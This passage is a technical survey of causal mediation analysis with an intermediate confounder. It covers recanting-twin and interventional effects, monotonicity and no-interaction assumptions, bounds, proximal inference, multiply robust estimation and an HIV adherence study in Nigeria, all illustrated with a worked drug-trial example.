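Díaz, and later Vo, Díaz and colleagues, applied the random draws to the witness itself. Let the recanting twins, T(1) and T(0), be random draws from the distributions of L(1) and L(0) among people with the same covariates. Wherever a counterfactual would need both L(0) and L(1) for one patient, a twin replaces one of them. Adherence still responds to the drug and to a side effect, whereas interventional effects are defined by drawing adherence directly.

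The decomposition takes the paths in the same order as the natural one given earlier. The definitions in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* give these values in the drug trial:

| Path | Counterfactuals compared | Twin effect | Natural effect in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→Y | Y(1) and Y(0, L(1), M(1, L(1))) | +0.2000 | +0.200 |
| A→L→Y | Y(0, L(1), M(1, T(1))) and Y(0, L(0), M(1, T(1))) | −0.0448 | −0.032 to −0.016 |
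| A→L→M→Y | Y(0, T(0), M(1, L(1))) and Y(0, T(0), M(1, L(0))) | −0.0576 | −0.080 to −0.064 |
| A→M→Y | Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) and Y(0) | −0.0360 | −0.036 |
| Leftover | | +0.0064 | None |

The two middle rows use the formula

$$\sum_{l,l',m}E[Y\mid 0,l,m]\;P(l\mid a_2)\;P(m\mid A=1,l')\;P(l'\mid a_4),$$

where $a_2$ is the treatment value behind the side effect that influences recovery directly, and $a_4$ the value behind the side effect that influences adherence. For A→L→Y, adherence is 0.56 in both terms and the side-effect rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the twin effect is −0.2 × 0.4 × 0.56 = −0.0448.

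Assuming that L(0) and L(1) are independent gives a different number from the recanting-twin effect for A→L→Y. The recovery rate with only this path active was 0.42 + 0.08q, where q is the share of patients who would have the side effect on both drugs. Under independence, q would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the effect, measured from baseline, would be −0.0784. Comparing Gong and Zhu's outcome for this path with ordinary recovery on the standard drug also gives −0.0784. This comparison uses a twin on only one side, while the published definition uses one on both. With a twin on both sides, the effect measured from baseline would be −0.2 × 0.4 × 0.82 = −0.0656. The remaining −0.0128 is the loss from breaking the link between side effects and adherence on the standard drug. It has nothing to do with the new drug, and the independence calculation would still give −0.0128 if the new drug left every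 patient's side effect unchanged.

The published version gives zero in that case. Each comparison holds the twin fixed and changes one path, using the patient's own L(1) and L(0). If L(1) and L(0) are the same, the two sides of the comparison are equal. If they differ, the patient's own values include both "yes" and "no", so the twin's value must be one this patient could have had. A path that affects no patient under any setting of the other paths therefore has a twin effect of zero. In Miles's population, both paths through adherence have a twin effect of zero, whereas the interventional indirect effect was 0.20.

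The twin effects equal the natural effects if L is not a witness, that is, if any of the arrows A→L, L→M or L→Y is missing. They also have the right sign if the path affects all patients in the same direction.

The leftover term arises because the twins cut the link between side effects and adherence. It equals the recovery lost from this cut at the new drug's side-effect rate (0.0192) minus the recovery lost at the standard drug's rate (0.0128). The term is zero whenever one of the three arrows is missing, so a value clearly different from zero shows that L is an intermediate confounder. It can also be zero when all three arrows are present, as in Miles's population.

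Liu, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis*, show that the formulas of six approaches to mediation are combinations of two expressions. Only one allows a witness to appear twice with independent values. Recanting-twin effects have the same formulas as a version of separable effects that allows for a variable like L. A researcher can therefore interpret an estimate as either kind of effect, depending on whether they believe that the treatment has separable components.

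### What twin effects can reveal about natural effects

Liu and colleagues state that twin effects have the same sign as natural path-specific effects. This requires the path to affect everyone in the same direction. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* examines what happens when it does not.

The two kinds of effect are equal if L and M do not interact in a linear model of the outcome. Even if L and M interact, the effects are equal when all the equations are linear and the treatment changes L by the same amount for everyone with the same covariates. Otherwise they can differ by an amount that depends on the unknown correlation between L(0) and L(1).

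For binary outcomes, the analysis derives limits on the difference. Both systems identify the joint effect of the two paths through L, and the two paths' errors add up to at least the gap between these joint effects. In the drug trial, the joint effects are −0.1024 and −0.096, so the errors add up to at least 0.0064, or at least 0.0192 given the range of q. The upper limit for A→L→Y is about 0.58, which is too large to be useful for an effect of this size. That limit allows for a witness of any kind. With a binary side effect, q alone implies that the error is at most 0.029.

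A simulation then compared signs and rankings. It varied the correlation between L(0) and L(1), the drug's effect on L, the effect of L on M, and the interaction of L and M, in 320 combinations for each type of data. With a continuous mediator, the two systems disagreed in these shares of the combinations:

| Type of L | Type of Y | Different ranking of the paths | Different sign for A→L→Y | Different sign for A→L→M→Y |
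|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

The abstract gives 56% as the highest figure for ranking, but the text gives 59.7%. Disagreements became more common as the correlation between L(0) and L(1) became more negative. The size of the leftover term did not predict them, so researchers cannot use it as a warning sign. When L and Y were both binary and the signs differed, the effects usually differed by less than 0.05. The combinations were not based on a real application, so these percentages do not estimate how often published studies go wrong.

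In the drug trial, the natural and twin effects rank the paths differently even though all the signs agree. The natural effect through A→M→Y is more harmful than the one through A→L→Y for every possible q (0.036 against at most 0.032), but the twin effects reverse the order (0.036 against 0.0448). A company that used the twin ranking to set priorities would address the direct harm of side effects before the dosing schedule. Twin effects are better suited to testing whether paths exist than to comparing the sizes of their effects.

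| Quantity | Identifiable with a witness | Adds up to the total effect | Zero when no individual has the effect | Describes an experiment one could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural indirect effect through M | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect through L and M as one block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the treatment can be split |
| Interventional effects, one mediator | Yes | No | No | Yes, if a lottery can set M |
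| Interventional effects, several mediators | Yes | With the leftover term | No | Yes, if lotteries can set L and M |
| Recanting-twin effects | Yes | With the leftover term | Yes | Not as defined |

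## Recovering the original effect with bounds, monotonicity or proxy variables

Recanting twins replace the effect along A→L→Y with a different quantity. In the drug trial, the original effect is −0.088 + 0.08q, where q is the share of patients who would have the side effect on both drugs and can be anything from 0 to 0.2. A researcher who wants to keep the original target can look for an assumption that determines q, check whether q matters, or report the full range of possible effects.

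### Monotonicity

Suppose the new drug never prevents a side effect that the standard drug would have caused. The 20% of patients who would have the side effect on the standard drug would then all have it on the new one, so q = 0.2. The trial now determines the size of every group:

| Patients who would have the side effect | Share | Chance of recovery with only A→L→Y active |
|---|---|---|
| On neither drug | 0.4 | 0.56 |
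| Only on the new drug | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| On both drugs | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.436, compared with 0.508 at baseline, so the effect is −0.072. Researchers call the assumption monotonicity because switching drugs can change a patient's side effect in only one direction.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2012), in *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects*, proved that monotonicity identifies the natural direct effect when there is a single binary witness. Their result also covers several binary witnesses, such as nausea and headaches, if each is monotone and they arise independently of one another. With one witness, the formula has one term per group:

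$$\begin{aligned}E[Y(1,M(0))]={}&P(L=0\mid A=1)\,\mu(0,0)\\&+\big[P(L=1\mid A=1)-P(L=1\mid A=0)\big]\,\mu(1,0)\\&+P(L=1\mid A=0)\,\mu(1,1),\end{aligned}$$

where $\mu(l,l')=\sum_m E[Y\mid A=1,l,m]\,P(m\mid A=0,l')$. In the drug trial this is 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.636. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.128 and the matching indirect effect −0.060.

Data can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If the new drug had the lower side-effect rate, it would have to prevent side effects in some people, which violates monotonicity. The actual rates, 0.2 for the standard drug and 0.6 for the new one, are consistent with monotonicity, but also with a new drug that causes no side effects in anyone who gets them from the standard drug. The assumption is plausible if the new drug is a higher dose of the same ingredient, and less plausible if the ingredients differ.

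Rudolph and Díaz (2022), in *Efficient and flexible estimation of natural mediation effects under intermediate confounding*, argue that monotonicity is most credible in trials that randomize an offer and where the witness is whether people take it up. They apply this to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly gave families in public housing a voucher for renting privately. The witness is whether the family moved to a lower-poverty neighbourhood within a year. A voucher should not prevent a move that a family would have made without one.

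In the analysis of about 2,100 boys, the voucher raised the risk of a psychiatric disorder 10 to 15 years later by 3.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 5.72) through changes in their schools and in how often they changed home or school. The direct effect was close to zero. The method assumes that no unmeasured cause affects both the boys' school and housing conditions and their later health, once the analysis adjusts for the voucher, the move and the baseline covariates. This assumption is probably harder to defend than monotonicity.

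When the witness has three levels, monotonicity no longer determines the whole table of possible response pairs. The table has nine cells. Monotonicity empties three, and the observed rates give only five independent equations for the other six, so one number stays free. With four levels, three numbers stay free. *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* (Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues, 2026) encounters this problem in a 522-participant Finnish trial of lifestyle counselling to prevent diabetes, where weight is the mediator and a three-level score for diet and exercise is the witness. The paper's method leaves one free number for each combination of baseline covariates.

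*Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints* treats the general problem of identifying a counterfactual when some functions in the graph are known to be monotone.

### No interaction

The unknown q also drops out if L and M do not interact in the equation for Y. Suppose that the recovery equation were

$$P(Y=1)=0.2+0.2A+0.4M-0.1L,$$

so that the side effect costs a patient 0.1 whether or not they adhere. With only A→L→Y active, the average recovery rate is then

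$$0.56(0.2+q)+0.46(0.6-q)+0.40(0.2-q)+0.30q=0.468$$

for every q. The effect is −0.040, which is the rise of 0.4 in the side-effect rate multiplied by −0.1.

The general reason is that without an interaction the expected outcome splits into two parts, $E[Y\mid a,l,m]=f(a,m)+g(a,l)$. The average of the general counterfactual $Y(a_1,L(a_2),M(a_3,L(a_4)))$ then splits as well:

$$\sum_{l',m}f(a_1,m)\,P(m\mid a_3,l')\,P(l'\mid a_4)+\sum_l g(a_1,l)\,P(l\mid a_2).$$

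Each part uses the side-effect distribution under only one treatment, so the dependence between L(0) and L(1) does not matter. The effects along all 16 sets of paths in the graph become identifiable. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele proved the result for natural direct effects. Their result does not require monotonicity, and the witness can be continuous or have any number of levels.

Researchers can check this assumption if L, M and Y share no hidden causes. The assumption fails for the drug trial's original numbers. The check has to use differences in probability, because a logistic regression with no product term usually implies an interaction on that scale.

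*Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) applies a similar idea to a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome. The assumption that this cause does not interact with the mediator can replace the usual assumption that no such cause exists.

Robins and Richardson considered two other ways to determine q. One is to assume that L(0) and L(1) are independent. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015) call this biologically unlikely in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, because a patient's reaction to one drug should help predict the reaction to another. The other way is to assume that L(0) determines L(1) exactly, which the drug trial contradicts. Since 20% of patients have the side effect on the standard drug, an exact rule could only produce a rate of 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% on the new one, and the observed rate is 60%.

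### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Monotonicity and the absence of interaction identify the effect only if the errors are also independent. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri (2014), in *Bounds to Evaluate the Pure/natural Direct Effect without Cross-world Counterfactual Independence*, drop all these assumptions and derive a range for a binary mediator. They keep the form of the earlier bounds for a graph without a witness, and change only the recovery rate at each level of adherence, which becomes

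$$r_m=\sum_l E[Y\mid A=1,l,m]\,P(l\mid A=1).$$

In the drug trial, $r_1$ = 0.68 and $r_0$ = 0.40, while 82% of patients adhere to the standard drug. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is then between 0.50 and 0.86. Subtracting the baseline rate of 0.508 gives the last row of this table:

| Assumptions | Natural direct effect in the drug trial |
|---|---|
| Independent errors and monotonicity | 0.128 |
| Independent errors | 0.112 to 0.128 |
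| Neither | −0.008 to 0.352 |

Most of the precision comes from independent errors. Without that untestable assumption, the trial doesn't even settle whether the direct effect is positive.

Miles and colleagues extend the wide bounds to mediators with more than two values and show that these bounds remain valid if a hidden variable affects both L and Y. They also derive narrower bounds for a discrete witness under independent errors, the case in the middle row. With a many-valued witness, the calculation is a linear programming problem because the effect is a weighted sum of the proportions of patients with each pair of responses, and the data determine only the row and column totals of these proportions.

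In data on HIV patients in Nigeria, they found that conclusions about how much of a therapy's effect runs through adherence depended somewhat on these choices. They advise researchers to justify untestable assumptions on scientific grounds and to report bounds alongside the point estimate.

A sensitivity analysis shows how the effect varies between the bounds. The researcher picks a parameter that the data don't determine and recomputes the effect for each plausible value. Readers can then judge which values are realistic. In the drug trial, a natural choice is d, the share of patients whom the new drug would spare a side effect. Then q = 0.2 − d, and monotonicity is the case d = 0, which gives q = 0.2.

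| Share spared the side effect, d | Effect along A→L→Y | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.072 | 0.128 | −0.060 |
| 0.05 | −0.076 | 0.124 | −0.056 |
| 0.10 | −0.080 | 0.120 | −0.052 |
| 0.20 | −0.088 | 0.112 | −0.044 |

Without monotonicity, the harm along A→L→Y would be slightly larger, and no value of d changes a sign. The last two columns always add up to 0.068. Valtanen and colleagues' formulas have the same structure, with the unknown term added to the direct effect and subtracted from the indirect effect. Their sensitivity parameter therefore shifts diabetes-free time between the two effects and leaves the total unchanged.

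Varying d does not account for a hidden common cause of M and Y, but bounds exist for that problem too. *Interval identification of natural effects in the presence of outcome-related unmeasured confounding* (2024) describes Ding and VanderWeele's lower bound on the natural direct effect, which allows such a cause if it is independent of the treatment given the measured covariates. A point estimate requires more information about the hidden cause, for example from proxy variables.

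### Proxies and bridge functions

Suppose patients choose their drug, and conscientious patients choose the new one more often and recover more often. Half of all patients are conscientious. On the new drug, 80% of conscientious patients and 40% of the others would recover, so the recovery rate would be 60% if everyone took it. Among patients who chose it, 70% are conscientious and the recovery rate is 68%.

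Nobody recorded conscientiousness (U), but the records show whether each patient wears a seat belt (W), which 70% of conscientious patients do and 30% of the others. Adjusting for W as if it were U gives 0.67, which is hardly better than 0.68, because W is a poor copy of U. Proximal causal inference uses W differently. It looks for a function h(W), called a bridge function, whose average within each type of patient equals that type's recovery rate:

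$$0.7\,h(1)+0.3\,h(0)=0.8,\qquad 0.3\,h(1)+0.7\,h(0)=0.4.$$

The solution is h(1) = 1.1 and h(0) = 0.1. These values are not probabilities, so h(1) can exceed 1. Half of all patients wear a seat belt, so the average of h is 0.60, which is the correct answer. To compute this average, the researcher needs only W for each patient, not the hidden variable.

The researcher cannot write down those two equations, since they involve U. A second proxy supplies two others. Let Z record whether the patient had read about the new drug beforehand:

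| Patients who chose the new drug | Conscientious (hidden) | Wear a seat belt | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had read about it | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Had not | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Requiring the average of h to match the recovery rate in both rows gives 0.62h(1) + 0.38h(0) = 0.72 and 0.54h(1) + 0.46h(0) = 0.64. The solution is h(1) = 1.1 and h(0) = 0.1, as before. The rows differ only in their mix of the two types, so a function whose average matches the recovery rate in both rows also matches it within each type.

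This works under three conditions:

- W may influence the outcome, but once U is known, it must have no connection to the treatment or to Z.
- Z may influence the treatment, but once U and the treatment are known, it must have no connection to the outcome or to W.
- The groups defined by Z must differ enough in their mix of types. Researchers call this completeness. If U has five categories, Z needs at least five.

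Two papers from 2026 use proxy variables to recover the effect along A→M→Y. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, use proxies for a hidden confounder, while *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* uses proxies for the hidden recanting witness.

| | Bai and colleagues | *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* |
|---|---|---|
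| What the proxies stand for | A common cause U of A, L, M and Y | The witness L |
| Is L measured? | Yes | No |
| Hidden common causes allowed | Any that U includes | Only between L and Y |
| Bridge functions in the main formula | Three | Two |
| Final average runs over | Everyone | People on the baseline treatment |

### A hidden confounder with a measured witness

If U affects all of A, L, M and Y, then L, M and Y form one recanting district, and observational data don't determine the total effect either. Bai and colleagues measure the effect along A→M→Y with the other paths active, so they need the average of Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))). Leaving out covariates, they solve three equations in turn:

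$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y\mid A=1,M,L,Z]&=E[h_2(W,M,L)\mid A=1,M,L,Z],\\
E[h_2(W,M,L)\mid A=0,L,Z]&=E[h_1(W,L)\mid A=0,L,Z],\\
E[h_1(W,L)\mid A=1,Z]&=E[h_0(W)\mid A=1,Z].
\end{aligned}$$

The equations replace Y, M and L in turn, with treatment set to 1, 0 and 1, as in the corresponding factors of the edge g-formula. The target quantity is the average of $h_0(W)$ over the whole population. W must now be conditionally independent of L and M, as well as of A, given U, and Z must be conditionally independent of L and M given U and A.

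A second set of bridge functions, which depend on Z instead of W, reweights patients by how likely they were to get each treatment. Combining the two sets gives four formulas for the same quantity, and the recommended estimator is correct if the functions in any one of them are right. The researchers simulated 500 datasets of 1,000 people in each of five scenarios. The estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 95.2% to 96.6% of datasets. For estimators based on a single formula, the figure fell as low as 5.8% when the researchers misspecified the functions. All the simulated data satisfied the proxy conditions, so the results don't show how the estimator performs with invalid proxies.

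The application uses 174,042 US birth records from 2016 to 2024, restricted to Asian mothers outside California. It tests whether adequate prenatal care reduces preterm birth by preventing preeclampsia, apart from any effect through smoking, which is the witness. Marital status serves as Z and high blood pressure before pregnancy as W. The estimated reduction in risk is 0.06 percentage points (0.03 to 0.07), or about six births in 10,000. Earlier analyses found that care raises the risk through preeclampsia, but they estimated an indirect effect that included the path through smoking, so the proxies may not explain the change of sign.

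The choice of W is hard to defend. The method requires that high blood pressure before pregnancy influence neither preeclampsia nor the number of visits, but it is a well-known risk factor for preeclampsia and a reason for doctors to schedule more visits. Completeness is also doubtful, because the hidden causes on the researchers' list include income, housing, stress, violence and racism, while marital status and high blood pressure take only a few values.

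The four single-formula estimates lie between 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, but this agreement is little evidence that the proxies are valid. If both sets of bridge functions solve their equations, the four formulas are algebraically equal whether or not Z and W are valid. Comparing the estimates can therefore reveal a poor model for a bridge function, but not an invalid proxy.

### A hidden witness

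Suppose the drug trial had not recorded side effects. The effect along A→M→Y requires the average of Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))), which is 0.472 when L is measured. Let W record whether a patient bought a stomach remedy, which 90% of patients with the side effect do and 10% of the others. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* uses two bridge functions. The first, $h_0(W,M)$, reproduces recovery on the standard drug, and the second, $h_1(W)$, reproduces the average of $h_0$ when adherence follows the new drug:

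| | Bought the remedy | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ for patients who adhere | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| $h_0$ for patients who don't adhere | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $h_1$ | 0.25 | 0.55 |

On the standard drug, 26% of patients buy the remedy, so the average of $h_1$ is 0.26 × 0.25 + 0.74 × 0.55 = 0.472, as before. The average is over patients on the standard drug because the effect depends on their side-effect rate. Treatment changes the distribution of L, but not that of a confounder such as U.

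As before, the researcher uses Z to find these functions, where Z could be a record of calls to the trial's helpline. The treatment may influence Z, but Z must not influence adherence or recovery. W must be unrelated to the treatment, adherence and Z once L is known. This condition on W fails if the remedy relieves the symptoms and so helps patients keep taking the drug.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the recommended estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93.0% of datasets in one set-up and 91.7% in the other. Simply using the proxies in place of the witness reduced this coverage to between 20.7% and 33.7% and made the mean squared error more than ten times as large.

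The application uses data on US high school students followed into adulthood to estimate how much a college-preparatory track changes hourly wages by raising test scores. Self-discipline and conformity are the hidden witness. Lateness, absences and homework time serve as Z, and suspensions, fights and arrests as W. The effect through test scores is +$3.18 an hour (1.17 to 5.20) with the other paths active and −$3.47 (−6.47 to −0.46) with them at baseline. An ordinary mediation analysis that ignores the witness gives +$4.18 and −$4.00, respectively, though the negative estimate is not statistically significant.

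The paper suggests that academic gains can lower wages when self-discipline does not grow with them. Invalid proxies could also produce this result. Students who are absent or suspended miss lessons, which probably lowers their test scores directly, but the method assumes that neither Z nor W has such an effect. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the track and later wages, although schools often assign students to tracks partly on the basis of ability.

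In both papers, the conditions on Z and W involve an unobserved variable, so the study's own data cannot confirm them. Both papers also assume cross-world independence, one given U and the other given the measured covariates. A researcher could test some of the proxy conditions by measuring the hidden variable in a small subsample. In the drug trial, for example, interviewing a few hundred patients about side effects would show whether buying the remedy predicts adherence among patients with the same side effects.

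## Estimating an identified effect from a sample

In the drug trial, the effect along A→M→Y is the average of Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))), which is 0.472, minus the recovery rate on the standard drug, 0.508. A real trial provides only a sample, so the researcher has to estimate both numbers. Several estimators exist for the first, and they differ in what the researcher has to model correctly.

### Plug-in and weighting estimators

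The plug-in estimator follows the edge g-formula: estimate each factor, multiply and sum. With three binary variables the factors are simple frequencies. With many covariates most combinations of values occur once or never, so researchers fit regressions instead:

1. Among patients on the standard drug, regress recovery on L and M.
2. Use this regression to predict recovery for each patient on the new drug from that patient's own L and M. Then regress these predictions on L.
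3. Use the second regression to make a prediction for each patient on the standard drug, and average the predictions.

In the example, step 2 gives 0.52 without the side effect and 0.28 with it, and step 3 gives 0.472.

A weighting estimator uses the actual recoveries of patients on the standard drug, weighting these patients so that their adherence matches that on the new drug. Each patient's weight is the probability of their adherence on the new drug divided by its probability on the standard drug, among patients with the same side-effect status.

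| Patients on the standard drug | Share | Weight | Recovery rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effect, adhere | 0.72 | 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.384 |
| No side effect, don't adhere | 0.08 | 0.2/0.1 = 2 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Side effect, adhere | 0.10 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Side effect, don't adhere | 0.10 | 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 0.472 again. This estimator needs the adherence probabilities on both drugs and, outside a randomized trial, each patient's probability of getting the treatment they got, but no model of recovery or side effects.

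A second weighting estimator uses the patients on the new drug. It gives weight 2 to those without the side effect and 1/3 to those with it, so that their weighted side-effect rate matches the standard drug's. It then replaces each patient's observed recovery with the recovery rate predicted for the standard drug. This estimator requires models of side effects and recovery but not of adherence.

If the mediator is continuous, the weights are ratios of densities, which are hard to estimate. Bayes' rule avoids this by showing that the weight equals the odds that a patient took the new drug given L and M, divided by the odds given L alone. The researcher then only has to predict treatment, which is a yes-or-no variable. For example, among patients without the side effect, a third took the new drug (odds 0.5), and among those who also failed to adhere, half did (odds 1). The weight for the latter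 group is 1/0.5 = 2, as in the table.

### Combining the models

Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *On semiparametric estimation of a path-specific effect*, combine these approaches in one estimator for the effect through M that excludes L. Write $b_2(M,L)$, $b_1(L)$ and $b_0$ for the results of the three regression steps, $w_M$ for the adherence weight and $w_L$ for the side-effect weight. Without covariates, the estimate is the average over all patients of

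$$\frac{1(A=0)}{P(A=0)}\,w_M\,(Y-b_2)+\frac{1(A=1)}{P(A=1)}\,w_L\,(b_2-b_1)+\frac{1(A=0)}{P(A=0)}\,(b_1-b_0)+b_0,$$

where 1(A=0) is 1 for patients on the standard drug and 0 for everyone else. The last term is the plug-in estimate. Each of the others checks one regression against the data and adds back its average error, reweighted to the right population. With covariates, all the probabilities and regressions also condition on them.

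The formula comes from the efficient influence function, which describes how much each patient's data shift the estimate. The variance of this function is the lowest that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions.

The table shows what happens in a very large trial when a researcher gets parts of the example wrong. The true average is 0.472.

| Mistake | Plug-in estimate | Correction | Combined estimate |
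|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery on the standard drug, for adherent patients with the side effect: 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 0.488 | −0.016 | 0.472 |
| Adherence to the new drug without the side effect: 0.7 instead of 0.8 | 0.440 | +0.032 | 0.472 |
| Side-effect rate on the standard drug: 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.448 | +0.024 | 0.472 |
| The recovery mistake, and adherence to the new drug with the side effect: 0.45 instead of 0.4 | 0.492 | −0.022 | 0.470 |

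The combined estimator has no error when only one model is wrong. In the last row two models are wrong, and its error is 0.002, the product of the adherence error (0.05), the recovery error (0.2) and the share of patients affected (0.2). The plug-in estimate is off by 0.020.

The models form three blocks: the treatment model, the adherence models, and the recovery and side-effect models. The estimate converges to the right value if any two blocks are correct, a property called multiple robustness. In a randomized trial the researcher knows the treatment probabilities, so only one of the other two blocks needs to be correct.

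Miles and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 5,000 people under each of four scenarios, one with all models correct and three with one block of models wrong. Each simpler estimator was biased in at least one scenario, while the combined estimator was centred on the true value in all four. But the combined estimator varied more than the plug-in estimator, and its estimates were still noticeably skewed at this sample size when only the treatment and adherence models were correct.

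### Confidence intervals with machine learning

If a parametric plug-in model is wrong, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows. A flexible machine learning method can reduce this bias, but Liu and colleagues point out that no general theory describes how plug-in estimates built from such methods vary between samples. The coverage of an interval around such an estimate, meaning the share of samples in which it would contain the true value, is therefore unknown.

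This problem is solved because the models' errors multiply. With 10,000 patients, the sampling error of an average is on the order of 1/100. If two models are each off by about 1/10, the product of their errors is also about 1/100. So if each model's error shrinks somewhat faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product becomes negligible next to the sampling error. Many flexible methods can reach this rate under reasonable conditions, but they could not reach the $n^{-1/2}$ rate that a plug-in estimator would need.

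Researchers also split the sample and make each patient's predictions with models fitted to the other parts, a step called cross-fitting. Otherwise a flexible model could fit the noise in a patient's own outcome, and its errors would look smaller than they are. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the patients' contributions to the estimate, divided by $\sqrt n$. With simple parametric models, Miles and colleagues recommend estimating the standard error by resampling the data instead, because this formula can be inaccurate when one of the models is wrong.

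For the drug trial with 1,000 patients, the influence function implies a 95% interval of about ±0.023 around the effect along A→M→Y and ±0.062 around the total effect. The effect along A→M→Y is smaller but easier to measure. It is the difference between two averages that both use recoveries on the standard drug, so most of the chance variation in recovery cancels.

Recanting-twin and interventional effects are harder to estimate when the mediator is a vector, such as a set of gene activity measurements, because the formulas for these effects average over a random draw of the witness. Liu and colleagues shuffle the witness among similar patients, so each patient gets a value with the right distribution but no link to the mediator. An ordinary regression on the shuffled values can then replace the averaging. Their R package, crumble, estimates six kinds of mediation effect with one algorithm.

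### More mediators

Zhou extends the estimator to K mediators in a known order, each of which can be a group of variables. The general version is "K+2-robust", meaning it is consistent if any one of K+2 sets of models is correct. With K=0 it reduces to the standard doubly robust estimator of an average outcome, and with K=1 to an earlier triply robust estimator of natural effects. With K=2 it includes the estimator of Miles and colleagues.

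An estimator that is robust to more kinds of model error by name, such as "triply" instead of "doubly" robust, is not necessarily more robust in practice. The doubly robust estimator of a total effect uses models for the treatment and the outcome. The triply robust estimator adds a mediator model, which could also be wrong. The number can also change with the effect. For K=2, the general result lists four sets of models, but the effect along A→M→Y has only three, since L and Y use the same treatment value and their models belong to one block.

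### The null paradox

Some combinations of ordinary regression models cannot represent a zero effect. Shpitser gives an example that combines a linear regression for the outcome with a logistic regression for L, neither with interactions, and credits Robins and Wasserman (1997) with identifying the general problem, called the null paradox.

Suppose the drug comes in several doses a, and the researcher wants to know how recovery, now measured on a continuous scale, depends on the dose when everyone has adherence m. If L and Y share hidden frailty, the correct formula averages over L, and under these models it becomes

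$$\alpha_0+\alpha_1a+\alpha_2m+\alpha_3\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta_0+\delta_1a)}}.$$

Suppose the dose does nothing for recovery once adherence is fixed, so the true curve is flat. Higher doses still cause more side effects, so $\delta_1$ is not zero. Side effects still predict poor recovery, because frail patients have more of them, so $\alpha_3$ is not zero. The expression is then a straight line plus an S-shaped curve. A line can meet such a curve at no more than three points, so the sum cannot be flat across four or more doses, and in a large enough sample the researcher would find an effect that does not exist.

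More flexible regressions reduce the problem, and some estimators avoid it. The first weighting estimator for A→M→Y, for example, uses no model for L or Y. If the drug has no direct influence on adherence, all the weights are 1 and the estimated effect is exactly zero.

### HIV treatment in Nigeria

Much of this work grew out of one dataset. In *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy*, Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2014) analysed 48,345 adults in Nigeria who started HIV treatment between 2004 and 2010 on one of five drug combinations. They wanted to know whether some combinations worked better because patients found them easier to take for reasons other than toxicity, such as the number of pills and rules about meals.

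- L combined laboratory signs of toxicity with adherence in the first six months.
- M was adherence of at least 95% in the next six months, according to pharmacy refills.
- Y was virologic failure, meaning that the drugs did not suppress the virus by the end of the year.

The researchers allowed unmeasured biological factors to affect baseline health, toxicity and failure, but assumed that nothing unmeasured affected both later adherence and failure. Under these assumptions, the effect along A→M→Y has no recanting district. They used the plug-in estimator with logistic regressions.

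The table compares each combination with the tenofovir and nevirapine combination, which had the highest failure rate (10.7%). All five also contain lamivudine or a close equivalent. The intervals follow from the published standard errors. A negative share means the effect through later adherence was in the opposite direction to the total effect.

| Combination | Observed failure | Risk ratio for failure (95% interval) | Share of the total effect along A→M→Y | Path effect significant at 5%? |
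|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenofovir, efavirenz | 5.5% | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.63) | −1% | No |
| Zidovudine, efavirenz | 8.0% | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.86) | −10% | Yes |
| Zidovudine, nevirapine | 8.2% | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.89) | −5% | Yes |
| Stavudine, nevirapine | 8.3% | 0.92 (0.79 to 1.06) | −66% | Yes |

The −66% share is large mainly because the total effect in its denominator is so small. Multiplying the shares by the total effects gives relative changes in the risk of failure of between about −4% and +6% for the significant path effects across the ten pairs of combinations. Miles and colleagues give no intervals for the path effects themselves. Eight of the ten were significant, of which four helped to explain the better combination's advantage and four reduced it.

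Pill counts and meal rules therefore explain little of the difference between these combinations, though the study may understate their role because its estimate excludes any effect through early adherence, which is part of L. Virologic failure results were missing for 42% of patients, and only 9,931 patients had complete records, so the researchers imputed the missing values. An analysis of complete records alone ranked the combinations differently. The estimates for stavudine may also be confounded, because the data did not record some of its toxicities.

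A second analysis applied the multiply robust estimator to the same patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune strength. Four path effects were significant. The largest positive one explained 44% of the advantage of zidovudine with nevirapine over zidovudine with efavirenz. In the first analysis, the efavirenz combination did better on virologic failure, but the effect through adherence reduced its advantage. Both results suggest that patients found the efavirenz combination harder to take.

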